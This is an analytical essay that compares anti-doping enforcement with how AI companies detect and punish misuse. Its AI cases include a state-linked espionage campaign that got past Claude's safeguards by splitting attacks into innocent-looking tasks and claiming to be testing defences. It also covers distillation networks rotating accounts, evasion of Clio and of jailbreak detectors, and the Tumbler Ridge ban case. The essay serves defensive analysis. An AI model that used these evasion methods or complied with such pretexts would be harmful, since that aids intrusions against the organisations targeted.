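In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to the Chinese state. The group's software split each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and the operators told Claude they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences.

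The group's sustained activity exposed it. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could match. Anthropic first published the rate as thousands per second and corrected it a day later. It has not said when the campaign began or how long the group went unnoticed.

Investigators spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts as they found them. They identified about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack.

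The investigators could not rely on everything in Claude's output, because it sometimes included stolen passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Logs are good evidence of what someone asked a model to do, but investigators need the victim to confirm any break-in that appears in the output.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. An espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 hacking techniques. The median was 16, but several low-risk users exceeded 30, so a simple count of techniques would not have singled out the group. It stood out because its software linked the techniques into attacks that ran with little human help.

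This finding supports looking at how an account's actions are ordered and connected, as well as how many there are. It doesn't show how well such a detector would work, because the study included no honest users. An honest user, such as a security firm that tests its clients' networks with AI agents, may also link many techniques at high speed. The 832 accounts were a small selection, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail about them. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons in the second half of 2025 alone, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

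### Networks that copied Claude

Some misuse is invisible even in an account's full history. Distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers, is a common and legitimate technique, but Anthropic's terms forbid using it to copy Claude without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic described further, larger campaigns in September.

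| Company accused | Period Anthropic counted | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 during one ten-day period |
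| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not reported |

Anthropic measured the traffic during these periods, but the campaigns may have lasted longer. The 24,000 accounts in the February disclosure averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would be unremarkable for a business. Many of the prompts were also ordinary, such as one that asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. But Anthropic noticed that hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

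Other signals came from outside the text. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Anthropic used network addresses and other technical data to link the campaigns to particular companies, and sometimes to individual staff. It has described this evidence only in outline, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In the Alibaba investigation, banning the first pool of accounts moved the traffic to the second. Some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so two companies' campaigns could look like one if investigators grouped accounts only by the network they used.

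Groups of honest accounts can also look suspicious. A university class may send the same exercise from hundreds of accounts in one evening, and employees' accounts may share a company credit card. Coordinated timing, repeated prompts and shared payments are stronger evidence together than separately, but a reviewer would still need to rule out an ordinary explanation.

### Does an AI account have a usable baseline?

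The passport relies on several facts about athletes that may not hold for AI accounts. The most important is that healthy blood changes within limits, whereas honest users change jobs, projects and interests. A personal history is useful only if one person varies less than people differ from each other. In the simple model used earlier for haemoglobin, a long history narrows the expected range by this proportion:

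narrowing = 1 − within-person deviation ÷ √(within-person deviation² + between-person deviation²)

An athlete's own history narrows the expected range for haemoglobin by 51 percent, given standard deviations of 5 g/L within one athlete and 9 g/L between athletes. Suppose an AI company measures the share of each account's weekly requests that concern computer security, and accounts' averages differ with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. If a shop's customer-service assistant varies by only 1 point from week to week, its history narrows the range by 89 percent. History is of little use for a freelance programmer whose share varies by 20 points as jobs come and go, because it narrows the range by only 9 percent.

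An athlete's blood profile also describes one person, whereas an AI account can have many users. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a single account was reselling access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A profile averaged across those customers wouldn't describe any of them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, who therefore didn't know they were using Claude or breaking its rules.

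AI companies can collect enough readings more easily than anti-doping agencies can. Most athletes in the growth hormone data gave only one sample, while a busy AI account can produce hundreds of requests on its first day. But a fraudulent account may have no period of legitimate use to compare those requests with. The reseller had opened its account shortly before using it, so the resale traffic would have looked normal against the account's baseline.

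Users can also choose much of what a detector measures. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests used to copy a model with unrelated customers' requests. Athletes can dilute a blood sample, but they can't add someone else's normal readings to their biological passport.

Finally, passport reviewers look for changes with a known biological cause. High haemoglobin with few young red cells has few possible explanations. A sudden rise in an account's activity could be due to theft, a new employee or a new product. Companies that adopt a new model on its release day may all change their behaviour at once, much as athletes' blood values change together at an altitude camp. A detector could allow for this by comparing each account with similar ones over the same days.

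### When a personal baseline still helps

Personal baselines work best for detecting stolen accounts, because a stolen account may have a long, steady history of legitimate use. If a thief starts using the key for a shop's customer-service assistant to probe other companies' networks, the change should stand out.

Someone who steals a key can still hide in the owner's traffic. In 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys, which blended the requests with those of the owners. In another case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack further victims.

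Suppose a thief sends 500 requests a day through a customer's account. If the customer is a small firm that normally sends 300 a day, with a standard deviation of 50, its total would rise by ten standard deviations. If the customer is a bank that normally sends 100,000, with a standard deviation of 5,000, its total would rise by only 0.1 standard deviations. Large customers therefore need a separate baseline for each key or application, and a detector that checks the kind of work as well as its volume.

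Comparing accounts with each other is more promising for new, shared or resold accounts, because it does not require a history of honest use. A network that keeps replacing its accounts may go on using the same payment methods, timing or prompts. When a lone attacker uses one new account, there is no history or group to compare it with, so the detector has to rely on the content of the conversations.

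As in sport, a suspicious profile is better for choosing what to examine next than for proving a violation. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some could also have had harmful uses. Selecting accounts by institution gave investigators a manageable number of cases, but an institutional link was poor evidence that any one researcher was dangerous.

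### Finding patterns without reading conversations

A company can also look for patterns across conversations without showing its staff individual ones. In Anthropic's Clio, a model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each cluster. Analysts see these descriptions on a map and can colour the clusters by features such as size, growth or how often Claude refused.

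*Clio* reports that the system assigned 94 percent of 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics to the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about 49 dollars, so a billion would cost roughly 490,000 dollars at the same rate. Analysts don't need to know in advance what kind of misuse they are looking for, much as the passport can help detect doping with new drugs.

Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were writing spam with the free version of Claude, designed to rank highly in search engines. A single request would look harmless, but a large cluster of nearly identical requests gave analysts a reason to investigate.

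Clio's privacy protections also limit what it can find. It discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes clusters whose descriptions still contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how private information could be extracted from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few. Someone's plans for an unusual attack, spread over 40 conversations, could therefore be missing from the results. If the requests resembled ordinary programming, they might instead be grouped into a large cluster that looks harmless.

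Anthropic's published analysis also left out business customers, including everyone who used the API. Much of the copying traffic came through the API, so a study that left out the same customers would have missed it.

A Clio cluster describes what a group of users did without identifying them, much as blood results from a championship can suggest how many athletes doped but not which ones. To ban the spam network, Anthropic must have traced the cluster back to the accounts behind it. Doing so requires access to records that the summaries are designed to hide, and even then the accounts may have been opened under false names.

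## Doping bans and whether they deter

A doping ban applies to a named person, who cannot get around it by opening another account. The athlete can lose four years of competition, as well as medals and income. It is much harder to tell how many athletes bans deter, because those who were tempted to dope but decided against it leave no trace. Stored samples further complicate the question. They make a penalty more likely, but it may come only after the athlete has spent the prize money and retired.

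### What an athlete can lose

Under strict liability, any amount of most banned drugs in an athlete's sample establishes a violation. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps this rule. It adds that the rule covers a drug the athlete took before joining the sport, if traces remain in a later sample.

The athlete automatically loses the result of the competition where testers took the sample, along with any medal, points and prize money. The athlete normally loses later results too, up to the start of the suspension, unless that would be unfair. Without this exception, a positive retest of a 2016 sample could wipe out ten years of results.

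The ban comes on top of these losses. Its length depends mainly on the type of drug and on whether the athlete doped intentionally. The Code treats some drugs as "specified", which means athletes are more likely to have taken them for reasons unrelated to sport.

| Violation | Usual ban under the 2027 Code |
|---|---|
| Anabolic steroid or other non-specified drug | 4 years |
| The same, if the athlete shows it was unintentional | 2 years |
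| Specified drug | 2 years |
| The same, if officials prove intent | 4 years |
| Tampering with a test | 4 years |
| Supplying drugs or giving them to an athlete | 4 years to life |
| Third violation | Normally life |

Until 2015 the standard ban for a first offence was two years, which Dwain Chambers received for using THG. The 2015 Code doubled it for intentional doping. "Intentional" includes recklessness, where the athlete knew of a significant risk and disregarded it. According to WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*, more than 600 athletes and athlete commissions answered a consultation in 2025, and a majority favoured shorter bans for recklessness. The final text still counts recklessness as intentional.

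Repeat offenders face longer bans. If an athlete has already served a two-year ban and then commits a violation that normally carries four years, the second ban lasts between six and eight years.

A banned athlete may not coach other athletes who are under the Code, and may not train with a team until near the end of the ban. A banned swimmer may use the pool where the national team trains, but only in a separate lane and without joining the session. Anyone who competes during a ban, even in another sport, receives a second ban of the same length.

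A ban that follows a retest normally starts when officials decide the case. WADA does not count the years between the first analysis and the retest as a delay that justifies an earlier start. An athlete who is still competing therefore serves the whole ban. A retired athlete misses no races but loses the old results and the chance to coach.

### Why the rules bind athletes

Sports bodies can impose these penalties because athletes must accept the rules to compete. Federations have little choice but to accept them too. Wassong notes that federations that refuse to sign the Code cannot take part in the Olympics.

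WADA treats anti-doping rules as conditions of sport, separate from criminal and civil law, so a panel can ban an athlete without proving a crime. But an athlete's consent to these rules is limited, because a professional who rejects them has to find another profession. This makes a fair hearing more important.

### How an athlete can shorten a ban

An athlete who bears no fault serves no ban, though this is rare. It could apply if a rival spiked the athlete's drink despite the athlete taking every precaution, but not if a coach or spouse did it, because athletes are responsible for the people they trust with their food.

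In contamination cases, the penalty ranges from a reprimand to two years. The athlete must show where the drug came from and that any carelessness was not significant. An athlete who accepts the charge and the penalty within 20 days has the penalty reduced by a quarter.

The largest reductions go to athletes who help investigators. Officials can suspend up to three-quarters of a ban if their information leads to a case against someone else, and WADA can agree to suspend more in exceptional circumstances. WADA gives priority to information about drugs that are particularly hard to detect. An athlete who knows of no other offender may have up to 15 percent of a ban suspended for describing a method that has escaped the tests. Laboratories need this kind of information, as the THG syringe showed.

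WADA approved the 2027 Code on 5 December 2025, according to Sport Integrity Australia's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards*. Several of its changes concern athletes who may have done nothing wrong. The current Code allows shorter bans for contamination only when the source was a product, such as a supplement, and the 2027 Code extends this to any source, including intimate contact with someone who uses the drug. A four-year ban can also be halved if the athlete cannot find the source but reliable scientific evidence rules out intentional doping.

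Another change follows from the case of the 23 Chinese swimmers, which their national agency closed without announcing anything. From 2027, an agency that wants to drop such a case must first notify the athletes, impose any mandatory suspension and ask an independent expert for an opinion. If it skips this step or goes against the expert's advice, and an appeal later establishes a violation, the agency must pay the other side's legal costs.

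### Certainty, severity and speed

Deterrence theory, which comes from criminology, holds that a penalty discourages people more if it is likely, harsh and quick. What matters is how likely they think it is. A simple way to combine the three is:

deterrent weight = chance of the penalty × size of the penalty ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years of delay

The discount rate measures how much less a person cares about something for each year it is delayed. Suppose an athlete discounts at 10 percent a year and the penalty would arrive after 6.8 years, somewhat sooner than in most of the Beijing cases. The penalty then matters 1 ÷ 1.1^6.8, or about 52 percent, as much as an immediate one. A four-year ban after a retest would deter this athlete about as much as an immediate two-year ban, so the delay cancels the effect of the 2015 increase from two years to four.

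In the formula, doubling the chance of a ban has the same effect as doubling its length. In practice, a ban cannot take away more years of competition than the athlete has left, so someone who plans to retire in two years has little more reason to fear a four-year ban than a two-year ban.

Retesting makes a penalty more likely but slower, so its overall effect on deterrence could go either way.

### A simulation of stored samples

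Nobody has data linking rules for storing samples to how many athletes later dope, so Daniel Westmattelmann's team used an agent-based simulation in *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior*. In this type of computer model, many simulated individuals follow set rules and react to one another.

The model includes an event organiser that pays prize money, an anti-doping organisation, a laboratory and athletes. Forty percent of the athletes weigh the gains from doping against the risks. Another 30 percent are influenced by the people around them, 20 percent refuse on moral grounds, and 10 percent may dope by mistake. Doping briefly improves an athlete's fitness but damages long-term health.

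Each round represents a year. The athletes first decide whether to dope, and then they compete. The laboratory tests the top three and seven others chosen at random. A test catches a doped athlete 20 percent of the time, and athletes who are caught receive a four-year ban. The organisation also stores between two and ten samples for two to eight years and then retests them. A retest has a 20 percent chance of detecting doping after two years, 30 percent after four and 40 percent after eight.

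The team ran the simulation 20,000 times and fitted a formula to the results:

percentage of athletes doping = 44.78 − 0.38 × √(samples retested) − 0.62 × √(years stored)

A similar formula gives the percentage of athletes caught. The table applies both to the smallest and largest programmes.

| Retesting programme | Athletes doping | Athletes caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 samples, stored for 2 years | 43.4% | 0.4% |
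| 10 samples, stored for 2 years | 42.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 samples, stored for 8 years | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 samples, stored for 8 years | 41.8% | 2.2% |

The largest programme catches about five times as many athletes as the smallest but reduces doping by only 1.5 percentage points. Retesting more samples improves detection more than storing them for longer does, but longer storage deters doping slightly more. Both have diminishing returns. Extending storage from two years to four reduces doping by 0.36 points, while extending it from six to eight reduces it by 0.23.

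These effects are statistically significant, but with 20,000 runs even a tiny effect would be. The number of samples and the storage time together explain less than 10 percent of the variation in doping between runs. The level of doping is also uncertain. In a separate run meant to resemble real sport, with four samples stored for four years, 26 percent of athletes doped, but the formula gives 43 percent for the same settings. The direction of the effects is therefore more believable than their size, and the researchers warn against treating the results as empirical evidence.

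The simulation also assumes that no innocent athlete ever tests positive. The researchers justify this by noting that false positives are rare and that an athlete can ask for the B sample to be tested. But the assumption means that extra retesting never harms innocent athletes in the model, so the results cannot show when a programme has become too large.

The last two columns below show the simulated chance of detection multiplied by the discounted weight of the penalty, for an impatient athlete and a patient one.

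| Time of test | Chance of detection | Weight if discounted at 10% a year | Weight if discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After 2 years | 20% | 17% | 19% |
| After 4 years | 30% | 20% | 27% |
| After 8 years | 40% | 19% | 32% |

A retest after eight years deters a patient athlete more than one after four, because tests improve in the meantime. For an impatient athlete, the extra delay cancels that benefit. Either way, a retest should add some deterrence beyond that of the first test.

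### What athletes think would work

*Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* (Westmattelmann, Dreiskämper and colleagues, 2018) asked 146 elite German cyclists and track and field athletes to rate anti-doping measures from 1 (not effective) to 5 (very effective).

| Measure | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Better detection methods | 4.29 |
| Longer bans | 4.01 |
| A law against doping | 3.75 |
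| More retesting of stored samples | 3.73 |
| More frequent tests | 3.63 |
| Education | 3.56 |
| Higher fines | 3.25 |
| Leniency for dopers who confess | 3.00 |

The athletes thought retesting was moderately useful but preferred tests that work the first time. The survey may understate the effect of retesting today, because the athletes answered in the spring of 2015 and 2016, before most of the Beijing and London cases became public. They were also volunteers, and they judged what would work in general, which may differ from what would stop them personally.

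Westmattelmann and colleagues report that athletes in an earlier study by Huybers and Mazanov considered the threat of a later retest only half as strong a deterrent as the risk of prompt detection. This is close to the result of the discount example, although that example's 10 percent rate was only an assumption.

The low rating for leniency is surprising, since informants exposed both THG and the Moscow scheme. Athletes may dislike seeing a confessed doper return early. The cyclist Patrik Sinkewitz got a shorter ban for talking to the authorities and was caught doping again soon after coming back.

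Other research suggests that penalties are only part of what deters athletes from doping. In two interview studies, athletes who had doped said guilt and shame were stronger deterrents than tests or sanctions. But tests had failed to deter these athletes, so their answers may understate how well tests deter others.

Sports bodies could also deter more doping with the same number of retests by choosing the samples well. Goetsch and Salzmann studied this with game theory, which analyses how people choose when the outcome depends on what others do. According to *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior*, they showed that in theory some retesting plan minimises doping, and that a coordinated plan deters more than random selection.

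A simple example, which is not their model, shows why. Suppose officials have 100 samples, 30 of which came from medallists, and can retest 10. If they choose at random, every sample has a 10 percent chance of a retest. If they choose all 10 from the medallists, that chance rises to 33 percent for the athletes who had the most to gain from doping. But nobody else would then be retested, including an athlete who doped to reach a final and won no medal, so officials would probably want to keep a few random retests.

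### The gap between positive tests and doping

Between 0.7 and 1.2 percent of doping tests come back positive, while most estimates of how many athletes dope fall between 5 and 18 percent. Some of the positives come from athletes with a medical exemption, so the real gap is slightly wider.

Estimates of how many athletes dope vary widely with the method and the group of athletes. Westmattelmann and colleagues cite results of 1 to 15 percent from ordinary questionnaires and 10 to 62 percent from the randomised response technique, which uses chance to hide whether a person has admitted to doping. Suppose every athlete secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer a harmless question to which half of people would say yes, and those who get tails say whether they have doped. If 30 percent of all the athletes say yes, about 25 points come from the harmless question. The other 5 come from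 the half who answered the doping question, so about 10 percent of athletes have doped. A yes doesn't reveal that a particular athlete has doped, which should make athletes more honest, but careless answers can distort the result.

The share of positive tests is a poor measure of deterrence. If 20 percent of athletes in one sport dope and the tests catch one in 20 of them, 1 percent test positive. If 2 percent dope in another sport and the tests catch half of them, 1 percent also test positive, although doping is a tenth as common there.

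Even a perfect estimate of how common doping is would not be enough to establish whether bans deter it, because that also depends on how many athletes would dope if nobody tested them. Doping may be rare in a sport because athletes fear the penalties, or because drugs hardly help.

Changes over time are more informative, but they can also mislead. The share of positive tests has stayed near 1 percent since 2013, with no obvious change after the standard ban doubled in 2015. Longer bans may have had little effect, or they may have reduced doping while better laboratories caught a larger share of those who continued. The NFL's experience with THG is clearer, since the positives disappeared once players knew a test existed. But it shows only that players stopped using THG, and some may have switched to another drug.

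### The case against strict liability

Strict liability means athletes can be punished even if they never chose to dope. The threat of a ban may make athletes more careful about supplements, but it cannot deter someone from swallowing a drug they have no reason to suspect.

Proving contamination can also take longer than the ban. A ruling cut Simona Halep's ban to nine months because of a contaminated supplement, but it came about 18 months after she gave the sample.

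The problem is probably worse with old samples. An athlete accused after a retest might have to work out which supplement, taken up to ten years earlier, caused the positive result, when the container and receipts are gone. Newer instruments also detect smaller amounts, which are more likely than large ones to come from contamination. Stored samples can also help the athlete. If the athlete's other samples from the same weeks contain no trace of the drug, they may show that the positive result did not come from the last traces of a course of doping.

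WADA accepts that contamination is a real problem, but says that many athletes who doped also use it as an excuse. If officials had to prove intent, they would need evidence that usually only the athlete has. Tim Montgomery's case, which depended on a witness, shows how slow a case can be when a urine test does not settle it.

Strict liability is easier to defend for results than for bans. A medallist who unknowingly took a steroid may still have had an unfair advantage over the runner in fourth place, who also did nothing wrong. Disqualification corrects the result without blaming anyone. A long ban treats the athlete as a cheat, so it should depend on fault, and the Code partly ensures this by reducing bans for athletes who were less at fault.

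In a few cases, officials can avoid punishing athletes for accidental exposure by setting a threshold. The cattle drug clenbuterol has turned up in the urine of athletes who ate meat in Mexico and China. According to WADA, the current policy combines a minimum reporting level with an investigation. The threshold protects athletes who ate contaminated meat, but it may also protect a doper whose dose has almost worn off.

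### The Enhanced Games

All these penalties depend on athletes having nowhere else to compete. The Enhanced Games, a private event that encourages performance-enhancing drugs, now gives them an alternative. It was first held in Las Vegas in May 2026 and paid every competitor, according to *Enhanced Games Announces Swimming Events and Prize Money Format* (Folsom, 2026). *The Enhanced Games is betting big on steroids* (Murphy, 2026) reports that only one world record was broken but that athletes earned life-changing sums.

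Money seems to attract athletes to the Enhanced Games at least as much as the drugs do. The American swimmer Hunter Armstrong competed there without doping, and he says eight national-team swimmers, including Olympic champions, have asked him how to enter the next one (Stewart, 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*).

If banned athletes can earn a living at such events, they lose less from a ban, so the threat of one should deter them less. The same should be true of AI customers who can switch to a competitor. In sport, the alternative is still small and offers no Olympic medals.

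Sports bodies can also make it hard to return. The 2027 Code bars banned athletes from events run by professional organisers. This probably includes the Enhanced Games, so competing there could double an athlete's ban. Athletes who retire first are not bound by the rules while they are away, but WADA confirms that a federation may refuse to readmit someone who doped in retirement. Joining the Enhanced Games would therefore be much riskier for a swimmer who wants to race at the 2028 Olympics than for one whose Olympic career is over.

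## Account bans, identity checks and reports to the police

A banned athlete can't compete again under another name, but someone banned from an AI service may be able to open a new account the same day. AI companies can make a ban harder to escape by linking accounts to real people's identities, and in the most serious cases they can report the user to the police. Both measures also increase the harm to a user the company has misjudged.

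### Eleven million bans in six months

Anthropic publishes its enforcement figures twice a year. It reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). For the first half of 2026 it reported 11.4 million bans, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
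|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Ban totals are a poor measure of misuse because they count accounts, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 at once. The stated grounds for bans have also widened. In 2025 Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy, but Anthropic (2026) added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on where Claude is available. Someone who used Claude harmlessly from an unsupported country may therefore be counted alongside someone who wrote ransomware.

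The reversals don't give the rate of wrongful bans either. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic reversed 0.4 percent of its bans, but only about 3.5 percent of banned accounts led to an appeal. Innocent users may not bother to appeal, while a spammer with thousands of accounts may appeal every time. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, about 1.2 million bans were wrongful. If every innocent user appealed and won, the total was 42,000. Both estimates assume that Anthropic decided every appeal correctly. A company could get a better estimate by having people who took no part in the original decisions re-examine a random sample of bans.

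OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports, which US law requires, for the first half of 2026. It gives no total for bans or for users OpenAI reported to the police over threats of violence.

Enforcement also costs AI companies money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The estimate comes from the company's filing for a stock market listing. The IOC had a similar conflict of interest when it chose which Olympic samples to retest.

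### The argument for relying on bans

Redwood Research's 2024 essay *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* argues that monitoring and bans could prevent catastrophic misuse even if users can jailbreak every model. Its main example is a small group of non-experts who want help making a biological weapon. The essay assumes they would need answers to hundreds or thousands of queries, which would give the AI company many chances to catch them.

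Under this plan, the company would remove advanced biology from its general model's training data and offer it through a separate service. Customers of that service would have to show a passport and might pay five times the usual price. Several detectors, built differently so that one jailbreak is unlikely to get past them all, would check the exchanges. Human specialists would then read the most suspicious ones. If they found evidence of bioterrorism, the company would ban the customer permanently and inform the FBI.

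If each harmful query has the same independent chance of detection, then:

chance of being caught = 1 − (1 − chance per query)^number of queries

In Redwood's example, the detectors catch only 5 percent of a skilled attacker's queries, and the attacker needs to make 100 queries. The attacker's chance of being caught before finishing is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent. The company can therefore tolerate low sensitivity and set the detectors to flag only one query in 1,000 for human review.

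The chance of being caught depends heavily on the number of queries. It falls to 79 percent with 30 queries and to 40 percent with 10. Redwood acknowledges that a few very good answers might be enough to be dangerous, but thinks this is less likely.

The formula also assumes that each query has an independent chance of detection, but a jailbreak that gets past the detectors once will probably do so again. Suppose half of all attackers have a jailbreak that the detectors never recognise, and the rest face a 10 percent chance of detection per query. The average is still 5 percent, but the detectors will never catch the first group, however many queries those attackers send. Re-screening their queries later with newer detectors could expose some of them. Redwood suggests a version of this, in which the company audits recent queries that resemble a newly reported jailbreak.

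Even with a 99.4 percent chance of catching each attacker, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attackers succeeds is about 70 percent. To address this, Redwood proposes shutting the service down or substantially tightening restrictions on it if the FBI has more than three open investigations into its users.

Cybercrime needs a different approach because many people already know how to hack, and AI mainly makes their work cheaper. Redwood estimates that a company might keep the damage below $100 million if it lets no more than 100,000 criminal queries through, so it could miss many individual offences. But the company could not easily move programming to a separate service, and it might be unable to check the identity of every customer of its main model. Redwood accepts that bans might not work without identity checks.

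### The price of a new account

Suppose Redwood's attacker does not have to show a passport. The detectors still flag about five of the 100 queries, and the company closes an account each time, so the attacker needs about six accounts to finish. If each account costs 20 dollars, the project costs 120 dollars, and the attacker keeps all the answers.

A ban costs more if the account depends on something the offender can't easily replace.

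| What the account depends on | What the offender loses |
|---|---|
| An email address and a means of payment | About the price of a new account |
| A stolen key | Nothing of their own, though the key's owner may lose service |
| A verified identity | The ability to use the service under their own name |
| A company's contract | Access for the whole company |
| Approval to use a restricted model | Access that may be unavailable elsewhere |

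The companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude had little trouble replacing accounts. They used about 24,000 in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026. To make replacement harder, OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and take steps to stop the user from opening new ones, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). This works only if OpenAI can tell that the accounts belong to the same person.

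### Making accounts harder to replace

Anthropic has begun to check some users' identities through an outside company, Persona. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may have to show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and take a live selfie. Anthropic may require this when someone tries to use certain capabilities or during routine checks for abuse.

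An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to open another account, and it lets the provider give the police a name. But it only verifies who is present at the time of the check, and someone else may use the account later.

Trusted access goes further by limiting a powerful model to customers the company has approved. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, and Redwood's biology service would work similarly. A customer who loses approval may have nowhere else to get the same help. Trusted access also makes the base rate problem easier to manage, because the company has fewer customers to watch and knows what their work is supposed to be.

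Weak evidence suggests that tighter controls help. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that none of its published misuse cases involved Mythos or Fable models, except for one case of copying. But those cases covered December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out only in June, which left less time for attackers to misuse them and for investigators to detect it.

Anthropic shares intelligence with other companies and hopes its published cases will help them recognise similar activity. Sport goes much further, because a ban under WADA's Code applies in every sport that follows the Code. A shared ban list for AI users would need common rules about which violations count and a reliable way to match people across companies. It would also need an independent appeal, because one company's mistake could lock an innocent person out of every major model.

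Sharing information about methods carries less risk. If one company describes a new jailbreak or a pattern of coordinated accounts, another can search its own logs and judge what it finds. A tip about a particular person could likewise prompt a review rather than an automatic ban.

Legal action can penalize offenders in ways they can't escape by opening a new account. Redwood suggests that companies consider suing offenders for breach of contract and referring serious cases for criminal investigation. Both depend on identifying the offender and on a court being able to reach them, which may be difficult when the offender lives abroad or works for a foreign state.

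### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and six people at a local school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. The company had closed the account for violating its policy but had not found "credible and imminent planning", which it required at the time before contacting the police.

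About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account and some recommended telling the police, but leadership overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 lawsuits filed in September by people who were at the school. They allege that the public relations team overrode the safety team. OpenAI says that the executive the plaintiffs blame had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

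The attacker got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who returned, but it missed this account until after the shooting. In a case like this, a ban alone can make the danger harder to see, because the user moves from an account the company was watching to one it doesn't know about.

OpenAI had lowered its threshold for contacting the police by the time O'Leary wrote to the minister on 26 February. Reviewers had previously looked for signs of credible and imminent planning. The new criteria account for people who may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the June 2025 account under these criteria.

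O'Leary said only that the change had happened "several months ago", and Global News asked OpenAI for the exact date. The wording suggests that OpenAI changed the criteria before the shooting. The date matters because OpenAI could then have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned and reported this one in time for the police to act. Its existing detector had already found the account, so it would not have needed a better one. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack.

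In March the minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year and decide which to refer to the police. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that OpenAI would not comment on the request. Solomon said the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him such a review was already under way. OpenAI does not appear to have published the results, so it is unclear how many old cases it reviewed or reported.

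### Judging old conversations by new rules

When AI companies punish users, they should follow sport's principle of judging old evidence by the rules in force at the time of the conduct. If a company first prohibits a use in November, it can stop a customer from continuing it but shouldn't ban the customer for having done it in June. If the use was already prohibited in June, the company can fairly ban the customer even if it found the violation with a detector developed later.

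The threshold for calling the police is different again, because a police report is meant to protect people who may still be in danger. If OpenAI learns that its old criteria missed an important warning sign, it has good reason to recheck old cases. It would be hard to defend ignoring a credible threat just because it predates the improved criteria.

A report to the police can harm an innocent person, even if the company doesn't mean it as a punishment. Suppose a company flags 10,000 people for violent conversations, and one of them would go on to attack someone. If the company uses a looser threshold and reports 500 of them, including the attacker, the police would investigate 499 people who were not going to attack anyone. Some might be writing fiction, expressing anger or describing threats they had received.

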